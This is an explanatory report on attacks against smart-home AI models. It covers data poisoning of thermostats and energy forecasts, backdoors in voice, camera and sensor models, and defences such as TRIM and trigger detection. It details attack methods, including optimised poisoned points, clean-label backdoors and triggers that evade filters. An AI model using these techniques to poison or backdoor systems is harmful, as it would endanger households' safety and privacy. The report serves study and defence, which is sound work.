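# Data Poisoning, Model Tampering and Unauthorised Access in AI-Run Smart Homes

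## Where AI sits in a smart home and how it can be attacked

In a smart home, the lights, locks, heating, cameras and appliances connect to a network, so people can control them by phone or voice and the devices can also act on their own. A smart home platform consists of the devices, the hub that links them and runs automations, the phone app, the maker's cloud service and the voice assistant. Google alone has connected more than 800 million devices to its platform, according to *Gemini for Home* (Akella, 2025).

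Early platforms followed rules that people had written, such as switching on the hall light if the door opens after sunset. Current ones also use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. The result is a model, which is essentially a large set of numbers, called weights, and the structure that uses them. Models in the home now recognise faces, predict when people will return and interpret spoken requests.

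An attacker can corrupt the examples a model learns from (data poisoning), change the finished model (model tampering), or reach the AI or its controls without permission (unauthorised access). Unauthorised access is far older than machine learning, but a home with many models gives an intruder more information to read and more systems to control.

### An example household

An example household of two adults and a child has a voice assistant, a front-door camera that recognises people, a learning thermostat, a smart lock, a robot vacuum and a hub. Makers differ in where they put their AI models. In this household, the models are placed as follows.

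| Equipment | Model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | Wake-word detector | Speaker |
| Voice assistant | Speech recognition and language model | Cloud |
| Camera | Person detector | Camera |
| Camera | Face recognition | Cloud |
| Thermostat | Learned heating schedule | Thermostat |
| Robot vacuum | Obstacle recognition | Vacuum |
| Hub | Prediction of the family's routines | Hub |
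| Smart lock | None: it obeys the hub and the app | – |

According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, an Echo speaker listens locally for the sound pattern of the wake word and then streams audio to the cloud, where a more powerful check confirms the word before Amazon's systems transcribe and interpret the request. Three Echo models could turn speech into text on their own chips, but they still sent the text to the cloud for the AI to act on, according to TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests*.

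Cameras divide the work differently. In Google's design, which Akella calls "split compute", a model on the camera picks out key frames and adds descriptive data, and the cloud uses these along with the video for features such as written descriptions of events. Ring (2025), Amazon's camera company, told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that its face recognition runs in the cloud. According to The Ambient's *We took our privacy concerns to Google*, Google said that an older product, the Nest Hub Max, stores its face model and matches faces on the hub. Where the model is kept affects who can get at it. A burglar can steal a hub, while a face model in the cloud is exposed to the maker's staff and to anyone who breaks into the maker's systems.

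The lock has no model, but it is where a model's mistake can do the most physical harm. The security company ADT tried to use face recognition from Google's Nest cameras to help unlock doors and disarm alarms, according to 9to5Google's *Google Home will try to make Nest Cam ‘Familiar Faces’ more reliable*. The article also describes that recognition as unreliable even when nobody is attacking it.

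### From data to a running model

The thermostat's model is the simplest to follow from start to finish. Vasalou, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Doing cybersecurity at home*, built a heating controller called Squid whose entire model fits in one line:

T = T₀ − s × p

Here T is the target temperature, p the current price of energy, T₀ the temperature the household would choose if energy were free, and s its sensitivity to price. Squid starts with a preferred temperature of 22 °C and moderate sensitivity. Each time someone turns the dial, it re-estimates both numbers. Commercial thermostats use more signals, but their models pass through much the same stages:

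1. Collection. The maker gathers temperature settings, and perhaps motion data, from test homes or customers. Data poisoning can start here.
2. Training. A program adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the data. Whatever the attacker planted now shapes the model.
3. Packaging. Engineers compress the model and bundle it with settings and the code that loads it. From this point an attacker can tamper with the finished product.
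4. Update. The package travels over the internet to each thermostat, and an attacker who controls that channel can swap in another model.
5. Running. The thermostat reads the room and sets the heating. Anyone who can reach its controls without permission can command it, whatever the state of the model.
6. Retraining. The family's own adjustments go back in as new data, so poisoning becomes possible again, this time inside the home.

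Unauthorised access can occur at different points on this path. An intruder can break into the maker's data store, the update server or the family's account.

Researchers have studied some stages of an AI system's life more than others. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University for the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, divides that life into design, development, deployment and maintenance. Of the roughly 100 publications reviewed, 22 dealt with collecting and preparing data and 7 with distribution and maintenance, even though a thermostat spends nearly all its life in the maintenance stage.

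Retraining is the stage at which poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call poisoning hard to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases they document are Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. None was a home device, but all three kept learning after release from what outsiders sent them.

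Smart home products differ in how they learn from household data. Google's thermostat learns from temperature adjustments, and its owner can let it apply changes automatically or only after approval, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*. Requiring approval gives the family a chance to catch a strange schedule. The thermostat also uses motion in the home to detect changes in behaviour, such as people returning earlier, according to Google's *The Nest Learning Thermostat is smarter and sleeker than ever*. Ring says that it does not train models on the biometric data from its face recognition, which would rule out poisoning through that data. Amazon trains on customers' Alexa interactions and may keep using systems trained on a customer's data after deleting the data. Deleting a poisoned recording would therefore not necessarily remove what a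 model had learned from it.

A face recognition system typically has a network that turns each face into a list of numbers, and a library of examples for the people it knows. With Google's cameras, the household teaches the system who is who, and the system also uses body size and clothing colour when a face is hidden, according to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*. Google has since begun to update the library automatically with recent examples, 9to5Google reported. Adding a face to the library changes whom the camera recognises without changing the network's weights, so a false entry belongs with data poisoning.

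### Exact definitions of the three threats

Security engineers judge damage by three properties. Confidentiality means that only entitled people can read something, integrity means that a system does what its owners intend, and availability means that it works when they need it. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals the same way, but use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality". For generative AI, such as the assistant's language model, they add a fourth goal of bypassing the restrictions the owner has placed on the system's use. They also classify attacks by the type of AI, the stage of its life cycle that is attacked, and what the attacker controls and knows.

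Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the model itself. For example, a houseguest could poison a learning thermostat's schedule by turning the heat down at six every evening for a fortnight, so that the family keeps coming home to a cold house. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI, covers changes to the data and to its labels, such as labelling a burglar's face as a family member's. Poisoning mainly damages integrity. It damages availability if it ruins the model's overall accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues also list it among the attacks on privacy in generative systems.

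Model tampering means changing a trained model's weights, structure or accompanying files. It includes model swapping, in which the attacker replaces the model with a different one that the system accepts as genuine. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* includes malicious code that runs when a device loads the model, and stresses that the attacker's change persists. Tampering damages integrity first, but it can also reduce availability if a corrupted file will not load, or breach confidentiality if hidden code copies camera footage.

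The closest NIST term, "model poisoning", covers a slightly different set of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues use it for any attack through control of the model or its parameters. This includes false updates that a compromised device sends during federated learning, in which many homes train one shared model by sending updates computed from their data instead of the raw data itself. Those updates fit better with poisoning than with tampering as defined above, because they corrupt a model while it is still learning.

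Unauthorised access means reading from, changing or commanding an AI system without the permission of those entitled to give it. It can damage any of the three properties, since an intruder may watch the camera's clips, have the assistant open the door or lock the family out of its own account. A person with a valid login can also gain unauthorised access. A US federal standard quoted in IT Law Wiki's *Unauthorized access* includes legitimate users who open something they have no permission to use. Unauthorised access as defined here also includes prompt injection, where a language model treats text, sound or images as instructions although its user did not give them.

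Vassilev and colleagues leave break-ins on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. Their scheme treats access as a set of capabilities, such as being able to query a model or control its parameters, but largely leaves out how the attacker gained them. MITRE's full *ATLAS* catalogue (2026) lists gaining access to an AI model as a separate tactic. This approach is more useful for a home, because a stranger abroad and a former partner may want the same thing and differ only in how they get in.

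### What falls outside the three

Some attacks fool a model that nobody has altered. A person might wear a jacket printed with a pattern that stops a camera's detector from recognising them as human. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion, and the altered input an adversarial example. The camera works as before once the jacket is gone. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen signal. To an observer, it looks much the same as evasion, but somebody had to plant it beforehand. An attacker who plants a backdoor through training data needs control over both the training and what the camera later sees. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires both.

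Other attacks extract private information from a model by querying it. Membership inference, for instance, tests whether a particular person's data was in the training set, and model extraction recovers details of the model itself. The attacker may use only a query service that is open to every customer. Downloading a family's recordings with a stolen password is unauthorised access, because the attacker takes the data directly and infers nothing from the model.

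Ordinary malware is harder to separate from attacks on the AI because it can run on the same vacuum or hub. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology study offers a workable test. A weakness that exists only because the system contains AI is an AI weakness, and one that would persist without the AI is a software weakness, though some are both. A program that uses the vacuum to flood websites with traffic would work even if the vacuum had no AI. Malicious code inside a model file, however, counts as tampering because the model carries it into the system.

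The study does not always follow its own rule. It labels insider threats as AI weaknesses, though a disloyal employee can just as well sabotage software that contains no model. Its 23 case studies mix real attacks with proofs of concept, and it cites the shortage of real cases as a limit on its conclusions.

### Two cases on the border

If somebody holds a hairdryer to a thermostat's sensor, the sensor gives a falsely high reading and the thermostat shuts off the heating. This is an attack on the input. The thermostat also stores the reading for the next round of learning, and when the model learns from it, the same reading becomes data poisoning. The two attacks differ in whether the wrong behaviour continues after the false input stops.

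In early 2023, Vasalou and colleagues simulated both kinds of attack on Squid in ten English homes whose families had agreed to join the study. In the simplest attack, they entered false target temperatures of 7.5 to 10 °C, two a minute for 20 minutes. These entries lowered the model's estimate of the temperature the family wanted, and the heating profile stayed wrong until somebody reset it. A second version spread the false entries over an hour and deleted the log records. The third attack fed Squid false energy prices for five hours. It did not alter the model, and heating returned to normal when the correct prices were restored.

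If a cold family had turned up the thermostat during those five hours, and Squid had stored their choice with the false price, the temporary deception would have become training data.

Switching to manual control was enough to get through the false-price attack, but the poisoned profile needed a reset, which also erased what Squid had learned correctly. Every household noticed the simplest poisoning, and only one instance of the second version went unnoticed, but half the households missed the false prices. Two participants noticed the cold but thought the AI was reacting normally to expensive energy. These detection rates probably overstate how often households would notice such attacks, because the researchers had trained the participants to spot them and paid £10 for each one they diagnosed.

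In the other case, an intruder uses a stolen password to log in to the maker's update server as an engineer and changes the thermostat model's weights. The login is unauthorised access, and changing the weights is model tampering. If the intruder had edited the stored temperature records instead, that would have been data poisoning, since MITRE explicitly allows for poisoning that follows a break-in. Under the UK study's test, the weak password is a software problem and the altered model is an AI problem. Both labels are useful because changing the password shuts the intruder out but leaves the altered model running.

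### Who might attack, and what they can reach

A remote stranger can reach anything exposed to the internet: the family's accounts, the device maker's cloud, public web pages that makers use as training data, and any message or document that the assistant reads. Google has made its Home app the one place to manage cameras, doorbells, thermostats and locks, so a stolen password could give an attacker access to all of them. Strangers usually know little about the inside of a cloud model, but they can buy the same camera the family uses and take it apart.

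The neighbour has fewer ways in, all of them physical. Home radio signals often carry through a party wall, a loud voice may reach the speaker through an open window, and anybody can walk past the front-door camera in the same coat every day. Without a login, the neighbour can influence little beyond what the devices sense.

A guest can talk to the assistant, turn the thermostat's dial and perhaps use the Wi-Fi. An abusive partner may have full rights to every device, and may have installed them. Vasalou and colleagues cite earlier research in which the most technically confident member of a household typically took control of the devices, which left the others with less say in their own home. Shared controls add to the problem. When djwadams (2023) found an unfamiliar name in the face library, someone replying on Google's Nest forum pointed out that every member of the home in the app can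 label the faces that the camera detects. Login security does not stop people who already have access, and what counts as unauthorised depends on what the people in the house have agreed to.

A compromise could also start further up the path, with a supplier. Google's camera programme gives other makers a reference design with recommended chips and image sensors, plus software that its own Nest cameras also use. Akella names Walmart as the first partner. One compromised component could therefore end up in several brands of camera. Vassilev and colleagues call designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

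An insider at the manufacturer may not need to break in, because their job can give them access to training data, models or the update server. Amazon, for example, has people review what it calls an extremely small sample of Alexa interactions and correct the system's interpretations, and those corrections feed into training. A dishonest reviewer could mislabel only the interactions they are given, but an engineer who can release updates could reach every home that installs them.

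## Poisoning the data from sensors, microphones and cameras

### How false data gets in

A dishonest employee can write false data directly into a maker's records. Anyone else has to introduce it indirectly, through a sensor, the connection between sensor and model, the household's own feedback, or a dataset that the maker obtains elsewhere.

An attacker may be able to corrupt a sensor's readings with sound, without opening the sensor. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) fixed an accelerometer, a chip that measures movement, to a pair of cooling fans and trained a program to recognise their normal vibration. During training, they played a tone of about 2,800 Hz at the chip, which produced false readings much like those from a fan with a weight stuck to one blade. The program learned these readings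 as a second kind of normal operation, so it reported nothing wrong when the researchers later ran the unbalanced fan. They had factory machines in mind, but a washing machine that learned its own vibrations in this way would have the same weakness.

An attacker on the home network can instead change readings on their way to the server. Billah, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Bi-level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data*, write this as

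s_a = s + i

where s is the list of true readings, i the attacker's additions and s_a what the server receives. The additions are zero for every sensor out of the attacker's reach. To escape notice, the others should also respect the usual relations between sensors, because a bedroom that suddenly reads ten degrees warmer than the landing outside it looks odd. Encrypting and authenticating the connection closes this route, though it does nothing about a sensor that reports false values in the first place.

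Many models learn from labelled examples, in which somebody has supplied the right answer, and user feedback can provide those labels. In label flipping, the attacker changes the answers but not the data. A member of the household could tell the camera's app that a stranger on the doorstep is the children's uncle, or dismiss real alerts as false alarms. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of spam filters, which become significantly worse at detecting spam when an attacker marks a small fraction of it as legitimate. It also describes an experiment in which neural networks fitted their training data perfectly even though the labels were completely random. A maker who checks only the training error could therefore miss the damage, which shows up when the model is tested on separate data.

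Public and purchased datasets expose a maker to attacks by people who have never been near the home. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), a paper on forecasting models for uses such as power consumption, considers a company that trains a private model on outside data. The attacker controls the dataset but knows nothing about the model's design. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that when software gathers the data automatically, an attacker only has to leave false items where the software will find them.

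### What regular retraining gives the attacker

Suppose the hub in the example household predicts when the family will come home by taking the mean of 20 evenings, and that the family arrived at 18:00 on all of them. An attacker adds five false arrivals at 23:00, perhaps by faking the signal from a parent's phone. The mean becomes

(20 × 18:00 + 5 × 23:00) / 25 = 19:00

and the heating comes on an hour late. The poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, is 5 out of 25, or 20%.

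If the hub used the median, the middle arrival time, it would still predict 18:00. The attacker would need 20 false evenings to move the median, which would then jump to 20:30. Real families are less punctual, so an attacker could shift the median slightly with fewer false evenings. If genuine arrivals were spaced three minutes apart, the five false late arrivals would move the median by seven and a half minutes.

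Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, argue that poisoning is becoming easier because makers now update many models regularly with new data. If a hub updates weekly, an attacker who fails one week can try again the next, and can watch how the heating behaves after each update to see what worked. Sometimes the attacker can also choose when the model trains. The program that Ino and colleagues attacked started training a new model whenever its readings drifted far enough from the old ones during the learning period, so the false vibration triggered the training.

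Retraining also works against the attacker, because data from older evenings is dropped, including those with false arrivals. To keep the heating wrong, the attacker has to keep supplying false arrivals.

A moving filter shows both effects. Suppose the hub rejects any arrival more than two hours from its current estimate, and each round of training uses 20 new genuine evenings and 5 false ones. In the first round the attacker enters 20:00, the latest time the hub accepts, and the estimate moves to 18:24. The limit is now 20:24, so the attacker enters that, and the estimate rises to about 18:29. It never gets past 18:30. In general, for a poisoning rate r and a tolerance w, the error settles at r × w / (1 − r). The filter has halved the damage here, but at a poisoning rate of one half the error would approach the full two hours, leaving the family's real arrivals at the edge of what the hub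 accepts.

### Choosing the most damaging false data

In the homecoming example the attacker can see at once which false time does most harm: the latest one the hub will believe. A model that forecasts energy use from dozens of temperatures, humidities and weather readings makes the choice much harder. Researchers write it as one problem inside another. In the notation of Jagielski and colleagues, it reads:

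choose D_p to maximise W(D′, θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ)

D_tr is the clean training data, D_p the attacker's points, and θ the model's weights. The lower line is ordinary training, in which the maker unknowingly fits the model to clean and poisoned data together by minimising the training error L. In the upper line, the attacker looks for the points that maximise W, the resulting model's error on a separate set of clean data, D′. An attacker who wants one particular mistake measures W only on the cases where they want it to occur.

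For the hub, θ is a single number, the predicted time, and L is the squared error, which the mean minimises. If the attacker adds p false arrivals, each d hours late, to n punctual ones, the prediction moves by p × d / (n + p). Five false arrivals, each five hours late, added to 20 punctual ones move it by 25/25, or one hour. If the maker had chosen absolute error for L, the prediction would have been the median, and the same five points would not have moved it.

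An attacker poisons larger models step by step. Jagielski and colleagues start with a set of false points, train the model on them, and calculate how the model's error would change if one point moved slightly. They move that point in the most harmful direction, retrain, and go on to the next point, stopping when the error no longer grows. The calculation is difficult because each point affects the error only through training. Müller and colleagues note that one standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, which makes it too slow for networks with millions of weights.

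Müller and colleagues therefore designed a much cruder attack called Flip, which needs no knowledge of the model. The attacker takes a similar dataset, picks the examples whose answers lie closest to one end of the plausible range, and moves those answers to the other end. For a heating forecast, this would mean recording almost no energy use on the coldest days. They tried the attack on data for choosing doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. False points equal to 2% of the data raised the median error of seven models by 29%. The 59 contributors to the real dataset had supplied an average of 1.7% each, so one contributor could supply nearly enough false data for an attack of this size.

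### Household energy forecasts

Billah and colleagues applied this method to household energy prediction, in what they describe as one of the earliest studies of poisoning in that area. They used a public dataset from one low-energy house, with ten-minute readings of electricity use, weather, and the temperature and humidity in different rooms. They trained three kinds of linear regression on it, each of which predicts energy use as a weighted sum of the inputs. Ordinary least squares puts no penalty on the weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares, and lasso regression penalises the sum of their absolute values, which pushes many of them to zero.

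The first stage of the attack introduced false readings in transit, and the second put optimised points in the training data. Before the attack, the models had similar errors, and in a worked case they predicted 579.96 watt-hours when actual use was 580. With 5% of the data poisoned, the mean squared error was highest for ordinary least squares, at 0.07, and lowest for ridge regression, at 0.04. The predictions for the 580 watt-hour case also changed.

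| Regression model | 1% poisoned | 4% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 6% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 44.07% | 95.17% | 139.25% | 186.28% | 281.46% |
| Ridge | 23.25% | 105.28% | 128.53% | 158.39% | 263.67% |
| Lasso | 27.46% | 118.17% | 145.64% | 169.79% | 287.96% |

A change of 288% would put the forecast at about 2,250 watt-hours. However, the figures for rates above 4% may be extrapolations. For all three models, every value from 5% upwards equals the value for 4% plus the value for a rate four points lower, to within rounding. For example, 44.07 and 95.17 add up to 139.24. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce this pattern. The figures up to 4% are still serious, since two of the three forecasts more than doubled at 4%, but they come from a simulation on stored data from a single house.

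Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, went further by using small neural networks and smart-meter data from 20 Australian households. They used federated learning, which has weaknesses of its own, to train shared models for pairs of homes, one of them malicious, and measured the damage in the honest one. The malicious home added either random noise to its energy data or noise from a second neural network, which the researchers had trained to cause the largest errors in a stand-in for the real model. Training this second network solves the two-level problem approximately.

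At the highest noise level, random noise raised the honest homes' error in forecasting electricity demand by 20%, and the designed noise raised it by 46%. Their error in forecasting solar panel output rose by 41% and 131% respectively. A household that relied on such forecasts might charge its battery at the wrong time of day. The test was deliberately severe, since half the homes were malicious. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier studies rarely assumed poisoning rates above 20%.

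In a second attack, the malicious home altered its data only between 10:30 and 12:30. This created a backdoor whose trigger, the signal that activates it, was the time of day. In that window, the designed noise raised the honest homes' solar forecasting error by 48%, but their demand forecasting error by only 9%. Most backdoors require the attacker to supply the trigger later, but this one would have made the forecasts go wrong every morning even if the attacker had left the system.

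Other backdoors in forecasting models are triggered by a pattern in the readings. In *BadTime* (2025), the attacker runs the service that trains the model, and later activates the backdoor by tampering with a few smart meters or falsifying their readings in transit. Measuring whether such an attack has worked requires comparing the model's forecasts with and without the trigger. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) tested several attacks on electricity data. With one of them, the model produced the attacker's chosen forecast 85% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. With another, the figures were 36% and 31%, so nearly all of the apparent success would have happened without the trigger.

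The attacker may also be the electricity company's own customer. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes research in which poisoned meter data misled the models that electricity companies use to detect theft. A household that wanted free electricity would already have physical access to its meter.

### Backdoors in voice models

To plant a backdoor in a voice model, the attacker

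1. takes a small share of the training recordings,
2. mixes the trigger, such as a click, into each of them,
3. changes their labels to the answer the attacker wants, and
4. puts them back for the maker to train on as usual.

In recordings that contain the trigger, the trigger predicts the label better than anything else, so the model learns to rely on it. The model also trains on recordings without the trigger, so it still does its normal job when the trigger is absent. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to BadNets, an attack on image models.

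Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended, and by the model's clean accuracy, which is how often it is right on ordinary inputs. A backdoor that lowers clean accuracy is likely to be found before the product goes on sale.

In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026), Xin, Lyu and Ma tested everyday sounds as backdoor triggers on two datasets and three models. Poisoning 5% of the samples gave an attack success rate of nearly 100% without reducing the models' performance on ordinary samples. Even short or quiet triggers worked. A natural sound can also set off the backdoor when no attacker is present, which makes the harm harder to predict. However, a family might eventually notice that their assistant misbehaves after a particular sound, such as a bird's song.

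Some attacks need less poisoned data. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes one that used software to convert recordings into another person's voice and succeeded 99.94% of the time with only 1% of the data poisoned. Another attack used the emotional tone of the speech as its trigger and succeeded up to 98.9% of the time, but it needed 5 to 10% of the data to be poisoned.

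Such results often come from editing sound files. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), for instance, a click made the model identify the speaker as somebody else, but the researchers added the click digitally in both training and testing. The click's energy ranged from half to twice that of the speech. In a kitchen, the attacker would have to play the click at the right moment, and walls, distance and the microphone would change how it sounded.

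One recent attack did work with sound from a real room. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a backdoor in speech enhancement software, which removes background noise from recordings. The trigger is clean speech itself, and the backdoored model responds with near silence. The researchers recorded 60 people's voices on a smartphone in a quiet room, half of them in Chinese and half in English. The attack succeeded with all the recordings on one model and with 96.7% on another. A voice assistant that relied on this software would receive almost no sound in quiet conditions, where it should work best. In a living room with the television on, the noise could keep the trigger from appearing. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, also report success with physically played sounds such as sirens, although they planted their backdoor by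 altering a finished model.

### Backdoors in camera models

With images, the attacker pastes the trigger into the picture. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) reports an experiment on a dataset of 1,595 people. Training on 500 poisoned images produced an average attack success rate of 99.19% and a clean accuracy of 98.34%. The researchers also made a version with two triggers. The attack succeeded 99.95% of the time when both were in the picture, but 1.2% of the time when either was missing. A backdoor like this would be very hard to discover by chance, because a visitor would have to arrive with both objects. As with the clicks, the researchers added these triggers digitally, so the results do not show that a person wearing them could get past a doorbell camera.

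Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) show in *DETOUR* how much a trigger's position and size can matter. They trained an object detector, a model that finds and names the things in a picture, on poisoned images with a small patch in the top left corner as the trigger. When the patch appeared in the same place and at the same size as in training, the attack succeeded up to 87% of the time. When they moved patches of different sizes to 144 positions across the whole picture, the average success rate was about 4%. An intruder can't count on standing where the camera will see the trigger in the right corner and at the right size.

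To address this, they varied the trigger during training. They pasted photographs of a mug, taken from several angles, into the training images at different sizes and positions, so that the model learned to react to the mug wherever it appeared. They report that this improved average success across positions by 71%. *CIS-BA* (2025) includes an attack that stops a detector from seeing a person, which a burglar would probably want. It reports success rates above 98% under difficult conditions with one trigger, and its experiments included real-world video and a standard collection of photographs.

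Motion sensor data can also carry triggers. Some homes use this data to work out whether somebody is walking, is asleep or has fallen. *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that recognises activities from sensor data. The attack success rate was above 80% at a poisoning rate below 10%.

A person who looks at relabelled samples may notice that the labels are wrong. A clean-label attack avoids this risk by keeping every label correct. The attacker adds the trigger only to samples that already belong to the desired class, for example by placing the mug in pictures of an empty porch. The model learns to associate the mug with an empty porch, and may later classify the porch as empty even when a person is standing next to the mug. This usually takes more effort than relabelling, because the model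 can learn the right answer from the rest of the picture and ignore the mug.

Clean-label attacks do not always need a trigger. Müller and colleagues describe earlier work that made a model misclassify one chosen image by adding a single correctly labelled sample to the training data. One sample was enough when the developer was adapting an existing model to a new task, but attacking a model trained from scratch required more elaborate poisoning. Adapting an existing model saves data and computing time, so makers of home cameras often have good reason to do it.

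### Checking where data comes from and whether it is plausible

The simplest defence is to record the provenance of each item of data, meaning who or what supplied it, when, and whether anyone has changed it since. A sensor can add a cryptographic signature to its readings, which exposes changes in transit. But a signature does not show that the source is honest or its readings correct. In the experiment with the fans, a genuine sensor would have signed the false vibrations. Provenance is more useful after an attack, because a maker who knows which data came from a bad supplier can remove it and retrain the model.

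Range checks reject values that are impossible or very unlikely. A minimum of 12 °C for target temperatures would have blocked the entries of 7.5 to 10 °C that Vasalou and colleagues used to poison their heating controller. An attacker who knew the limit could still poison the controller by entering 12 °C, but it would take longer. Müller and colleagues assume that attackers stay within a plausible range, and Flip still works. In the homecoming example, no sensible range check would reject 23:00, since people sometimes come home at that hour.

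Thermostat and hub makers could also compare data from different sources. If the data show a phone reaching home at 23:00 but the front door opening at 18:00, one of the two records is wrong. An attacker would then have to falsify both, unless the second sensor belongs to a family member who is out while the others are at home.

### Removing suspicious points

Outlier removal, which discards points that lie far from the rest, works against crude attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review of research on connected industrial equipment, describes an attack with artificially generated samples that cut a model's accuracy from 99.8% to 63.5%. Filtering brought it back to 96.7%. The review notes that the attacker in this experiment had direct access to the training data, which is a strong assumption.

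A careful attacker uses poisoned data that does not stand out as an outlier. *Integrating data intrusion defense strategy* presents an attack on solar power forecasts that succeeded despite outlier detection. The attack used explainable AI, a set of methods for finding out how a model reaches its predictions. The poisoned points that Jagielski and colleagues optimised also lie among the genuine data, and differ from it just enough to skew the model's predictions.

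Huber regression, a standard method that gives large errors less influence, performed very differently in two studies. In the warfarin experiment by Müller and colleagues, its error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. Jagielski and colleagues, whose datasets also included warfarin data, found cases in which its error was about 1,295 times that of their own defence. The type of attack may explain the difference. Flip, the attack in the first study, places its false answers at the extremes, where Huber regression discounts them, while the optimised points in the second study don't stand out in this way. A defence that passes a test with crude or random errors may therefore fail against somebody who has studied it. The same caution applies to *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025), which tests a forecasting method by raising or lowering randomly chosen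 values of electricity demand.

TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed, looks for the set of points that agree best with one another:

1. Estimate how many points the attacker has added, and fit the model to a random selection that leaves out that number.
2. Measure how far every point lies from the model's prediction.
3. Keep the points with the smallest errors, again leaving out the estimated number, and fit the model to them.
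4. Repeat the second and third steps until the result stops changing.

In the homecoming example, with an estimate of five false evenings, TRIM drops all the 23:00 arrivals and the prediction returns to 18:00. On their three datasets, Jagielski and colleagues brought the error to within 1% of an unpoisoned model's. Billah and colleagues report the same margin for their energy forecasts, with an average running time of 0.02 seconds.

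TRIM depends on the first step's estimate of how many evenings are false. If the hub's maker guessed two, three false evenings would remain and the prediction would be 18:39. If the guess were ten, TRIM would throw out five genuine evenings, perhaps the Thursdays when the family always comes home late. Müller and colleagues poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and tried guesses from 0 to 10%. Guesses that were too low or too high made the predictions worse. Their version, iTrim, searches for the best estimate, and in tests on 26 datasets they found that it was effective against the attacks they considered.

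Trimming also assumes that most of the data is genuine. If the attacker controls more than half, the false points may be more consistent with one another than the true ones are, and the algorithm could keep the wrong set. False points that differ only slightly from the true ones can also escape trimming. Five false arrivals at 18:20 would probably remain among a real family's scattered arrival times, but they would move the mean by only four minutes.

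Billah and colleagues used a different method for false readings in transit. Temperatures in a house tend to rise and fall together, so a large table of readings contains much less independent information than its size suggests. Their algorithm splits the table into a regular part and a small number of isolated errors, and discards the errors. They tested it on data from a total of 28 sensors and other sources, with false values only in the temperature sensors. It removed most of the damage, but the remaining error grew with the poisoning rate. An attacker who changed the readings of many sensors together would break the assumption that errors are isolated.

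### Looking for triggers

None of these methods works well against a backdoor, because the model gives good answers on ordinary data. The defender has to look for the trigger in the training data or the finished model's inputs, or for its effects inside the model.

Voice activity detection, which separates speech from other sound, can remove triggers such as birdsong before they reach the speech recogniser. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes how this countered an attack on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, because the trigger was not part of the speech. The defence fails if the trigger is a property of the speech itself, such as the speaker's voice or the acoustics of a particular room, because filtering it out would also remove the command.

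*STEP* (2026) detects triggers by altering a recording and checking whether the model's answer changes. Some triggers keep producing the same answer after changes that would make ordinary speech unrecognisable, while others stop working after a small change. *STEP* checks for both, and achieved an average equal error rate of 4.54%. At that setting, it misses 4.54% of triggers and raises a false alarm on the same share of harmless recordings. A family that spoke to its assistant 50 times a day would get about two false alarms daily, so a maker would probably choose a less sensitive setting, which would miss more triggers. An attacker who knew the method could look for a trigger that responds to changes much as speech does.

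*The Target Betrays the Trigger* compares two defences, SafeTime and TimeGuard, on electricity forecasts. Against the attack that had succeeded 85% of the time, SafeTime cut the success rate to 2% and TimeGuard cut it to 18%. SafeTime also lowered the forecasting error on clean data by about 30%, while TimeGuard raised it by 9%.

A defender with access to the model can examine its activations, the numbers that its internal layers produce for each input. A camera model may label both the mother's face and a stranger with the trigger as "family member", but produce different activations for the two. If the activations for one label fall into two separate groups, the smaller group is worth inspecting. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) applies a related idea to updates from many devices, using random noise as input. Grouping activations to find poisoned samples assumes that those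 samples form a recognisable group. An attacker can make the groups harder to separate by adding samples that contain the trigger but have correct labels, though this weakens the backdoor. *CIS-BA* reports that its attack on object detectors evaded mainstream defences.

A household can do hardly any of these checks itself. A family could compare the camera's behaviour with and without a particular object, but it would have to suspect that object first. The maker would have to inspect the training data or the activations.

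### Poisoning outside research

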